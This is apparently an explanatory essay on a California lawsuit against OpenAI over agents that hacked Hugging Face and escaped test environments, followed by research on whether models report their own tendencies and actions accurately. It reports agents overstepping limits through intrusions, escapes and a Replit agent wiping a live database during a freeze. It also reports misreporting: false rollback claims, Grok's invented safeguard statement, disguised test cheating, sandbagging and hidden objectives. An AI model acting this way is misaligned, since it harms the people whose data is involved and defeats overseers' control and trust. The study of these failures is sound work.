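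The complaint describes several incidents in more detail, alleging that agents gained access to the RubyGems code repository, a German website called DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state alleges that some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. These claims are better evidence than the total because each could be checked against the victims' own records.

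In July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the attack on Hugging Face, which it described as a compromise of a whole platform. It still says it has found no incident as severe. California disagrees, pointing to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The two sides may be measuring severity differently, since an intrusion into one health database could be smaller than the attack on Hugging Face and still matter more to the people whose records are in that database.

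The state also treats OpenAI's research as evidence. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited a study in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. In a lawsuit, this general finding about AI helps to show that OpenAI knew its supervision was becoming less reliable while it continued to build stronger models.

Bonta gives much less credit to statements that favour OpenAI. He calls the company's account of the attack "self-serving" and uses the same term for blog posts that it sent in response to his subpoenas. He says the rest of the response was public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state relies on some of the same publications when they help its case. This can be consistent, because parts of a statement can deserve different weight, as with Harris's story in *Williamson*. OpenAI had little reason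 to claim falsely that its monitors were not running, but it had a good reason to claim that they would now catch a similar attack.

Calling a post self-serving doesn't show that it is false, and the state has its own reasons to present the facts in a damaging way. OpenAI's claims about its improved safeguards may be accurate, but they would carry more weight if it produced logs from tests it has run since the improvements.

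The state's account of a later incident provides a partial check. The state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stopped it, according to IBTimes UK. In August OpenAI had announced that, for the most severe alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If OpenAI classed this alert as severe, its staff missed that deadline by about an hour and a half. If not, the state could ask why an escape did not count as severe.

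California is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations, and to make each defendant pay up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for one violation, so the state would have to prove at least 400 violations against a single defendant to reach the same sum. The number of violations counted therefore matters, but an order to change OpenAI's testing may matter more to both sides.

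### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the state is singling the company out for "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address its models' behaviour, including through detailed technical and independent reports. He denied that the company had stonewalled the Attorney General and said it had briefed the office several times.

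The state's statements give the reply some support. In a press release about the subpoena, the California Department of Justice referred to recent reports of critical cyber safety incidents "at multiple frontier AI labs". Bonta has sued only one of those labs over such incidents. But OpenAI disclosed a serious attack on an outside company, and California, OpenAI's home state, can reasonably start with the developer whose models caused the attack.

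The reply could also hurt OpenAI in court. If every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. If the labs identified it only afterwards, the reply would do less damage, but it would also be little evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care beforehand, since a careful company might have guarded against a problem that the whole industry shared.

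Pretrial discovery may settle some of the disagreement over stonewalling, because a court can order a company to produce internal documents and make its staff answer questions under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence from becoming public. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident.

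The suit is undecided. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, created a public nuisance or failed to cooperate with the investigation.

### A private suit over the same attack

Private plaintiffs can use a developer's published account without waiting for the state to act. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in California state court on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, and argues that the company plainly broke California law by failing to rein them in.

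OpenAI had already conceded part of this in its August account. It wrote that one of its teams saw an agent with unauthorised internet access in late May, and that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. A plaintiff can quote these admissions rather than find an employee willing to testify.

They fall short of the allegation, though. Seeing one agent misbehave in May is different from knowing in July that hundreds were attacking another company. OpenAI also said that the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand the significance of the earlier activity. The plaintiff would need internal messages to show that the warning reached those leaders, or would have to persuade the court that OpenAI is responsible for what any of its teams knew. But OpenAI can't prove that the warning never reached its leaders with its blog post alone.

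Both suits use statements that OpenAI did not have to publish, which may make other developers more reluctant to write detailed accounts of their failures.

### What other developers' silence shows

KQED reported that, as of late July 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Anthropic reported that an early version of its Mythos model broke out of an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, then went further than the researcher had asked. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed an escape by a different pre-release model, which had posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers had reported nothing similar.

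KQED cautioned that their silence does not mean nothing had happened, and OpenAI's record supports that caution. About a third of OpenAI's incidents were public when California sued. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a particular developer has lost control of a model during testing, and that a developer in that position would disclose it a third of the time. If the developer has disclosed nothing, the chance falls only to 50%. The calculation is crude, because the one-third figure counts incidents, not developers. It may also overstate how much other companies disclose, since OpenAI was already under investigation when it published many of its reports.

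A developer may also fail to report an incident because it has not noticed it. One team at OpenAI saw an agent on the internet weeks before the company understood that it had a serious problem, and OpenAI now has much more monitoring than it did then. A lab with weaker monitoring could honestly report that it knows of no escapes.

Silence is somewhat better evidence against a large attack on an outside company. Hugging Face found the intrusion in its own systems, published what it knew and called the police before OpenAI came forward. If another lab's models had attacked an equally alert company as noisily, the victim might well have reported it. But the victim might not know which developer to blame, as Hugging Face did not, and OpenAI's warnings to dozens of organisations suggest that some victims don't notice an attack. An escape that stays inside a developer's network may leave no outside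 record.

Readers who counted public incidents would rank OpenAI and Anthropic as the least safe developers, when they may only be the most open or the most closely watched. Comparing developers fairly would require the same definition of an incident, similar monitoring, and a duty to report incidents to someone who can check the reports.

SB 53 will not provide that comparison soon. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the report will be anonymised and will combine the developers' figures. It need not include incidents below the legal threshold. If the first report lists no incidents for 2026, that will not rule out a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

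## How well AI systems describe their own tendencies

Regulators who cannot see a developer's incident log can still ask its model whether it would lie under pressure, misuse a tool or abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Models answer such questions fluently, and the answers are easy to collect. Because the questions are about what a model tends to do, the log of a single task isn't enough to check the answers, so researchers compare them with the model's behaviour in many situations.

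### How researchers test a self-description

The standard test is to ask a model about a tendency, observe it in situations where the tendency should show, and calculate the correlation between its answers and its behaviour. A correlation of 1 means that answers and behaviour rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the answers don't help to predict the behaviour. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the answers account for, so at a correlation of 0.2 they account for only 4%.

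Some studies test whether models that call themselves cautious act more cautiously than other models. Others test whether a model can predict the situations in which it will misbehave most. Self-reports can correlate strongly with behavior and still give the wrong rates. If a model predicts that it will lie 5% of the time in one situation and 10% in another, and the true figures are 50% and 60%, it has ranked the situations correctly but badly underestimated both rates. Researchers therefore also measure the average error.

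### Questionnaires

Earlier studies mostly gave models personality tests written for people, so a poor match with behaviour might have shown only that human categories don't fit machines. To rule this out, Juan Manuel Contreras, an independent researcher, wrote 300 questions about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras asked every model each question 30 times and used the answers to compare the models on five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Then 151 people used the same traits to rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests.

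The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was .09, so the self-ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the human ratings. Even after Contreras corrected for measurement error, the correlations for four of the five traits were between -.18 and .26. The result for guardedness is the most informative because the human ratings were most consistent on that trait, yet the correlation was -.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

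Verbosity was the partial exception, with a correlation of .40, though in a sample of 25 models that could be due to chance. Self-rated verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies. On responsiveness, the AI judges' ratings correlated .53 with the self-ratings, while the human ratings correlated .18. A developer that used AI judges to check its model's self-description could therefore find more support for it than human readers would give. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the result needs to be replicated.

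A questionnaire can also fail because its statements concern different things from the situations in which behavior is observed. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld and colleagues at Google Research and two universities, reduces that risk by building the situations from the statements. The researchers reworded 155 statements from psychological questionnaires as advice a chatbot might give, then generated 2,262 short dilemmas from them. Each dilemma offered one action that fitted the statement and one that contradicted it, and three human reviewers had to agree that the dilemma tested the statement. In one dilemma, a user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland without checking their savings or work schedule. Every human annotator preferred waiting, but Grok 4 advised booking at once.

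Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-ratings with their behaviour only on dilemmas that divided people, since a model may follow an obvious social norm whatever its own tendency. The self-ratings often did not predict which models would show more of a trait. Some models tended to follow statements less the more strongly they agreed with them, though the researchers interpreted this as a lack of any reliable relationship.

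The finding that models rate themselves low on impulsiveness but mostly choose impulsive actions is weaker evidence, because a rating in the middle of the seven-point scale need not mean acting impulsively half the time, and the test instructions forced models to recommend one of two actions. The finding that self-ratings rank models poorly doesn't depend on where the midpoint lies.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) found an average gap of 22.7 percentage points between models' questionnaire scores and their behaviour. The largest gap was in impulsiveness, where models often described themselves as more prone to rash, emotional decisions than they proved to be. Behaviour also varied by about 23 points depending on whether a model was making a decision, giving advice or carrying out a task. A model may therefore have no single level of impulsiveness for a questionnaire to measure.

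### Predicting one's own misconduct

Questions about specific misconduct might work better than questions about character. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier models, the latter both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used nine public tests of behaviour, including tests for lying under pressure, cheating for points, misusing tools and blackmail. They divided each test into conditions, measured how often each model misbehaved in each one, and asked the model to predict those rates.

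In one test, a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and a simulated user then insisted on a different answer. Researchers measured how often the model gave in for each school or university subject. When asked to predict this rate, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject, so its answers could not distinguish one subject from another.

Averaged over models and tests, the predictions correlated with behaviour as follows:

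| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked directly how often it would do something | +0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, asked in which of two situations it would do it more | +0.22 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
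| Other models, shown the exact questions and asked about themselves | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

More information improved predictions of a model's behaviour, but asking the model about itself did not. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than its own answers did.

This result is partly due to how similar models are. On a test of factual knowledge, models found the same subjects hard, so only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to individual models, and self-reports could add little information. On a test in which a customer pressed an airline's AI agent to break company policy, nearly all of the variation was specific to individual models, but direct self-reports still scored only +0.01. Each model faced just seven conditions on that test, too few for a precise figure.

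In tests that Blandfort and Pawar ran between June and August 2026, the frontier models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than the smaller ones. The uncertainty was wide enough that the frontier models could still be modestly better, and stronger models have appeared since.

The models also underestimated how often they would misbehave. The rates they gave in direct answers were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates. The gap was 42 points on PropensityBench, which puts an agent under growing pressure to use a forbidden tool.

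### Why the answers go wrong

Contreras cites earlier work in which rephrasing a questionnaire could give the same model a nearly opposite profile. Other researchers found models agreeing with both a statement and its reverse, which moved scores by up to 1.5 points on the scale. In Contreras's own data, the ranking of the 25 models based on direct statements was unrelated to their ranking based on short scenarios aimed at the same traits.

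Blandfort and Pawar reworded their questions in slang and added that models do this sort of thing all the time. On PropensityBench, this stopped one model's denials, and its answers then correlated with its behavior at about +0.47. Other models kept denying the behavior or gave answers that predicted nothing. A regulator would not know in advance which wording suits which model. Repeating one wording would not reveal the problem, because the models' predictions were consistent, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95.

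**Flattering answers.** Contreras also cites a study in which, as models answered more questions, their answers shifted towards the socially approved end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. To isolate the effect, Blandfort and Pawar changed only whether a question asked about the model itself or about AI agents in general. Models predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the knowledge test, where a high score reflects well on a model, they rated themselves higher than AI agents in general.

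Clearer questions could make models' predictions about themselves more flattering. When the question described cheating in general terms, a small Gemini model predicted that it would cheat 75% of the time on average. When the question explained that cheating meant choosing a wrong answer for extra points, its prediction fell to zero. A survey method that let models admit misconduct without naming it did not improve the predictions. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as helpful and careful without making their behaviour match. This could happen even if the models do not want approval.

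Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI assistants, so a model can give a plausible account of itself by describing assistants in general. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this on a test of demographic bias, where the smaller models' answers correlated +0.74 with each other but only +0.35 with each model's own behaviour. They also asked six models to predict their own and each other's accuracy in different subjects, identifying each model by name. The five other models all predicted Llama-3.3-70B's results better than it predicted its own, with correlations of +0.29 to +0.50 against +0.07.

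Giving a model a record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to +0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside reader of the same records, scored +0.28. The useful information was in the record, and the model read it no better than an outside model did.

Asking an AI system about its state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask*, using eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Each probe measures a model's internal activity along a chosen direction. They found the direction for wellbeing, for example, by comparing the model's activity when it was told to act happy with its activity when it was told to act sad. Each model then held 100 conversations, and the researchers asked it to rate its state from 0 to 9 after every reply.

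The rating question moved the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary next message, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far. Where ratings and probe readings were related, the reading taken after the rating question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, while the reading taken before it explained 2.0%. A rating is therefore weak evidence of the model's state before the question.

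When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activity along a probe's direction, its rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But a rating was tied more closely to its own probe than to any other in only 9 of 32 cases, so a rating of focus, for example, might follow the probe for interest more closely than the probe for focus. The probes may also capture the tone of a model's writing more than any underlying state. The researchers did not test models as large as today's leading ones.

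Asking a model about its intentions can also change its behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about narrow intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a particular gambling game. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour was +0.40 across three tasks, about as high as the equivalent figure for people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing.

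The agreement largely disappeared when the task was in a separate conversation. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others' opinions, the correlation fell from +0.47 to -0.07, apparently because the earlier answer had been influencing the behaviour. For honesty, tested through the confidence that models attached to their answers, it fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, remained fairly predictable across separate conversations.

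Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking a model about its behavior in one conversation and observing that behavior in another. Asking in the same conversation might still be useful as a safeguard if stating a careful intention makes the model act more carefully, just as declaring themselves fit to fly may make pilots stop and think.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

Models can predict some of their own choices better than other models can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about replies they had not yet written, such as whether a number would be odd or even, or what a word's second letter would be. They trained each model on facts about its own behaviour, then trained a different model on the same facts. The two should have done about equally well if self-prediction relied only on the training examples, but the models predicted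 their own behaviour better.

Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without teaching it anything about its new habits. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

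The researchers suggest that a model predicts a property of its reply by internally working out the start of the reply and reading the property off that. This would explain why the models failed on longer replies, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama also lost its advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own behavior on a question that matters more for safety, whether it would give in to a doubting user. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

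Later studies disagree about how general the advantage is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict it more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, and the skill carried over to new kinds of prompts. But when they repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison on two small models, they found no evidence that the models had special access to themselves.

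Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that could reconcile some of these results with their own. A model might learn to report the next word of its reply because that word exists in some form inside the computation that produces it, but no single computation represents how often the model lies across thousands of situations. When they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict the behaviour covered by the training. The training also changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they used to behave.

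A more direct experiment tests whether a model can detect a change made to its internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity that a word such as "dust" produced in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey then told a model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and also named the concept.

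Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought in about 20% of trials at the best settings. It never reported one in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it say "yes" more often, so the injections weren't simply making it agreeable.

These figures make a positive report much more informative than a denial. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a correct detection has a likelihood ratio of at least about 7. If all the failed trials count as denials, a denial has a ratio of about 0.8 and would lower a 50% probability of an injection only to 44%.

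In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident, but when Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that the model's answer drew on that earlier activity, but also that tampering with the activity can make the model misreport its intentions.

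Lindsey stresses that failures are the norm, that the set-up is unlike ordinary use, and that models may invent the details they add about their experience. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injected thoughts, the model appeared to notice one in just 2 of 50 trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment on large open models. Those models could often tell that something was odd but not what it was, and they tended to guess common words such as "apple". A model's report that something is wrong may therefore deserve more weight than its account of what is wrong.

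Context can determine whether a model reports what it detects. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model that normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate at which it reported injected concepts rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

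### What a model's assurance is worth to a regulator

In Blandfort and Pawar's study on PropensityBench, every model said essentially that it would never use a forbidden tool. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never did so in the conditions the researchers scored, but other models did so often. Because models gave the same denial whether or not they used the tool, the denial had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a regulator's estimate of how likely a model is to use one.

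An admission might be more informative to a regulator, since few models volunteer one. But some models admit to faults too readily, as Llama-3.3-70B did in *Did you lie?*, so an admission is better treated as a reason to test the model than as proof of a defect. Testing is also easier with a model than with a person, because a regulator with access can put the model in the relevant situation hundreds of times, which would be impossible with a pilot.

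Asking a model to compare situations can help decide which tests to run first. Blandfort and Pawar found that answers about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour about as well as answers about the model itself, and understated it less. The measured behaviour of similar models is a better guide than either, but it can't show whether one model is worse than its peers, which a regulator deciding about that model needs to know. On the airline test, where models differed most, the correlation between a model's behaviour and that of other models was -0.09.

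Direct tests can also predict behaviour poorly. When Blandfort and Pawar tested models on new scenarios written from a general description of each test, the results correlated only +0.14 with behaviour on the original tests. The correlation was +0.56 for scenarios about blackmail and similar misconduct, so substitute tests are more useful for some behaviours than others. A regulator worried about an agent that fills pharmacy orders would still learn more by giving it realistic orders with planted dosing errors than by asking whether it checks doses.

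## AI systems' accounts of what they have just done

An AI agent that has just finished a task usually still has a record of its actions in the text it is working from. Its account of the task should therefore be more accurate than its description of its own character, just as a driver can say when he set off more reliably than how careful he is. The account is also easier to check, because a single log can be enough to confirm or refute it. But people often accept such accounts before anyone looks at a log, and in two widely reported cases what an AI system said shaped how the public understood a failure.

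### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. On the ninth day he found that the agent had wiped a live database of business contacts despite his order to freeze all changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during the freeze. It said it had, and that it had destroyed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. When he asked why, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking".

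In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database. His post is much better evidence than the agent's reply, because Replit could examine its own platform and had a strong reason to deny the deletion if it hadn't happened. The agent's reply is also weak evidence because Lemkin's question already contained most of what the agent admitted.

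The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the data because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. He then tried a rollback and it worked, according to his later post, which LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

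The agent's false claim exaggerated the damage, but it doesn't deserve the extra trust usually given to statements against interest, because an AI agent has no job or reputation to protect. Its claim to have panicked is even harder to assess, because nobody has published evidence of what led it to run the commands, and language models learn from people's accounts of accidents, which often mention panic.

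### Grok's statement about safeguards

On 28 December 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a sexualised image of two young girls on the social network X at a user's request. Users were also getting it to alter photographs of women to show them in underwear or bikinis. On 2 January 2026 Grok replied to a complaint that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

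Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) attributed the statement to the chatbot. Other outlets attributed it to the company, as in the headline of Aimuengheuwa (2026), *xAI Admits Safety Lapses After Grok Generates Inappropriate Images of Minors*. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors* (2026), cited "the company's acknowledgment of lapses in safeguards" as confirmation that the system had malfunctioned.

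xAI had acknowledged nothing. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official statement in the feeds of xAI, X's safety team or Musk. When Reuters asked for comment, it received an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*.

Grok's statements varied with what people asked it. The examples below come from Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), The Hill's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, and *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a lawsuit by a woman whose photograph Grok allegedly altered.

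| Grok's statement | What prompted it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It regretted the image, and xAI was reviewing the failure | A request for a heartfelt apology | The image was public, but xAI had announced no review |
| People upset by the image should perhaps log off | A request for a defiant non-apology | None |
| "We" had found lapses and were urgently fixing them | A user's complaint | Four days later, Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimwear or undress from Grok in under five minutes |
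| It had not made the woman's image and could not edit images | The woman's complaint to Grok | Her lawsuit says X removed the image from Grok's account on the third day |

A reader could have confirmed from the public posts that Grok was producing the images. The only evidence that xAI had found a fault and was fixing it was the chatbot's own text, and nothing suggests that Grok had access to the company's decisions. DW reported that X's safety team announced measures in mid-January to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. The announcement shows that the company eventually acted, but not that it was already acting on 2 January.

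Techdirt concluded that a language model cannot confess and only produces plausible text. This fairly describes Grok's apology, which Grok would have written for anyone who asked. But plausible text can still be informative if it would have been different had the facts been different. Several research groups have tried to train models to write reports that meet this condition.

### Training a model to confess

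An AI agent can know that it has cheated and still not tell its user. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly all the AI agents that cheated on its programming tasks recognised what they were doing. Their reports to users varied widely by model. Many described the special case they had added to the code in neutral terms, such as "compatibility value", without admitting that it broke the specification. Two AI judges classified the agents' reasoning and reports, and the study counted a classification only when both agreed.

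Ordinary training can encourage this, because it gives one score to an answer for many qualities at once, and an answer that hides a fault may score higher than one that admits it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores the admission separately:

1. The model answers the user, and the training process scores that answer as usual.
2. A new instruction asks the model for a confession. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
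3. A separate AI judge scores only the confession, for how complete and accurate it is.
4. That score affects how the model learns to confess and never changes the score of the original answer.

A model that cheated keeps any reward the cheating earned and gains a second reward by admitting it. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting exactly, so it labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" whether or not the numbers were right. In its confession, it reported that it had failed to meet the requirement.

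A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also be able to fool the judge of its confessions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which honest confessions would still earn more reward. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task would pass 10% of the time and a trick would pass 50% of the time, so the model gets more reward on average for using the trick. Denying the trick afterwards might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But a model that admits the trick can point to the code that performs it, which the judge can easily verify. If the judge accepts such admissions more than 50% of the time, the model gets more reward on average for admitting the trick than for denying it.

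OpenAI tested confessions by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to trick the judge in its answers. The same judge scored its confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence for trusting confessions about faults that leave a visible trace. The argument is less convincing for faults of motive, because the model can't point to a line of code that proves a motive.

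### How often confessions are wrong

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show what share of the misbehaviour went unreported. The unreported share would be about 7% if the model misbehaved in 60% of cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in 20%.

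The 4.4% does not include false admissions. Barak and colleagues report that when the model had not misbehaved, it usually claimed good behaviour or did not mention the fault, both before and after training. But when faults are rare, even a low rate of false admissions can make most confessions false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pharmacy agent skips its dose check on 2% of orders, confesses to 90% of those, and wrongly confesses on 5% of the rest. In 1,000 orders it would make 18 true confessions and 49 false ones, so only 27% of its confessions would be true. They could still be useful, because a pharmacist who rechecked those 67 orders would find 18 of the 20 skipped checks.

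The weakest result came from a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it appeared to confess less fully on this test than before. The researchers read the failures and found that in most of them the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit. An investigator might care most about that motive, because it distinguishes deliberate failure from poor performance.

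OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed. That is reassuring about deception, but it leaves unclear what the training improved. The tests pushed the model to misbehave in its answer, and most of them gave it no obvious reason to lie about it afterwards. The main change after training was that the model more often stated that it had failed, rather than that it was unsure. It may have become more thorough without becoming much more honest. A stronger test would use a model that has a reason to hide something.

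### Models with orders to keep a secret

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, ran such a test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They first gave it a small amount of extra training on 770 short examples. In each example, the model answered a school-level question, then truthfully said whether its answer was correct when asked. Half of the answers were wrong. None of the examples involved secrets.

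The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective, such as planning a day trip while passing the user's location to an outside email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had hidden goals. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 denied having any every time, so its denials carried no information. After the training, it nearly always admitted the objective, and it falsely admitted to one in only 0–1% of runs without one. The study reports a combined accuracy score (F1) of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. With equal numbers of runs with and without a secret, that implies the model admitted about 96% of its hidden objectives.

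An admission in these tests therefore had a likelihood ratio of at least about 95, and a denial about 0.04. If an investigator began with a 10% suspicion, an admission would raise it to over 90%, and a denial would lower it to under 0.5%. Few human self-reports are as informative. But the ratios apply only to the kind of secret that the researchers planted, which was written in the model's instructions.

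The model revealed less when asked what the secret was. Li and colleagues split each objective into three details and repeated the questions ten times. Depending on the task, the trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, and the untrained model revealed none. The trained model also responded poorly to questions about harm. The researchers suggest this happened because some of the objectives were undesirable without being obviously harmful, and because earlier training may have made models less likely to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe".

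The training also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when they conflicted with the user's, with the rate falling from 72% to 61%. Because the instruction to keep the secret came from the developer, some of the increase in candour may have come from this weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think it contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause, and recommend tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction.

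The model also admitted having an objective whether or not it had achieved it. Its success rate at the hidden tasks ranged from 45% to 100%, so it sometimes admitted to tasks it had tried and failed to complete, and an admission alone didn't prove that it had succeeded. The training didn't make the model any less likely to complete the hidden tasks.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested many ways of making models more honest. It used five situations in which Claude models lied, including three where the researchers had trained the model to lie or to conceal something. Initially, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Training them to answer honestly when users encouraged deception, on topics unrelated to the five situations, raised the rate to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty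 raised it to 65%. More elaborate techniques, such as altering the model's internal activity, did worse.

These rates are much lower than the near-perfect results for GPT-4.1, but the difference probably reflects the tests more than the training. GPT-4.1 was hiding something it could read in its own instructions, whereas some of Anthropic's models had learned in training to pursue a goal and deny having it.

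### Agents that report while they act

Confessions and interrogations come after the event, which may be too late to stop an agent from sending a file or changing a system. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool at the moment they did something covert (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, OpenAI alignment blog). The training data came from 45 simulated workplaces in which an agent had an ordinary task and a hidden one. The researchers inserted a call to the tool beside each step that served the hidden task.

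The researchers then measured how often an agent completed a hidden task without anyone detecting it, in 15 new environments.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |

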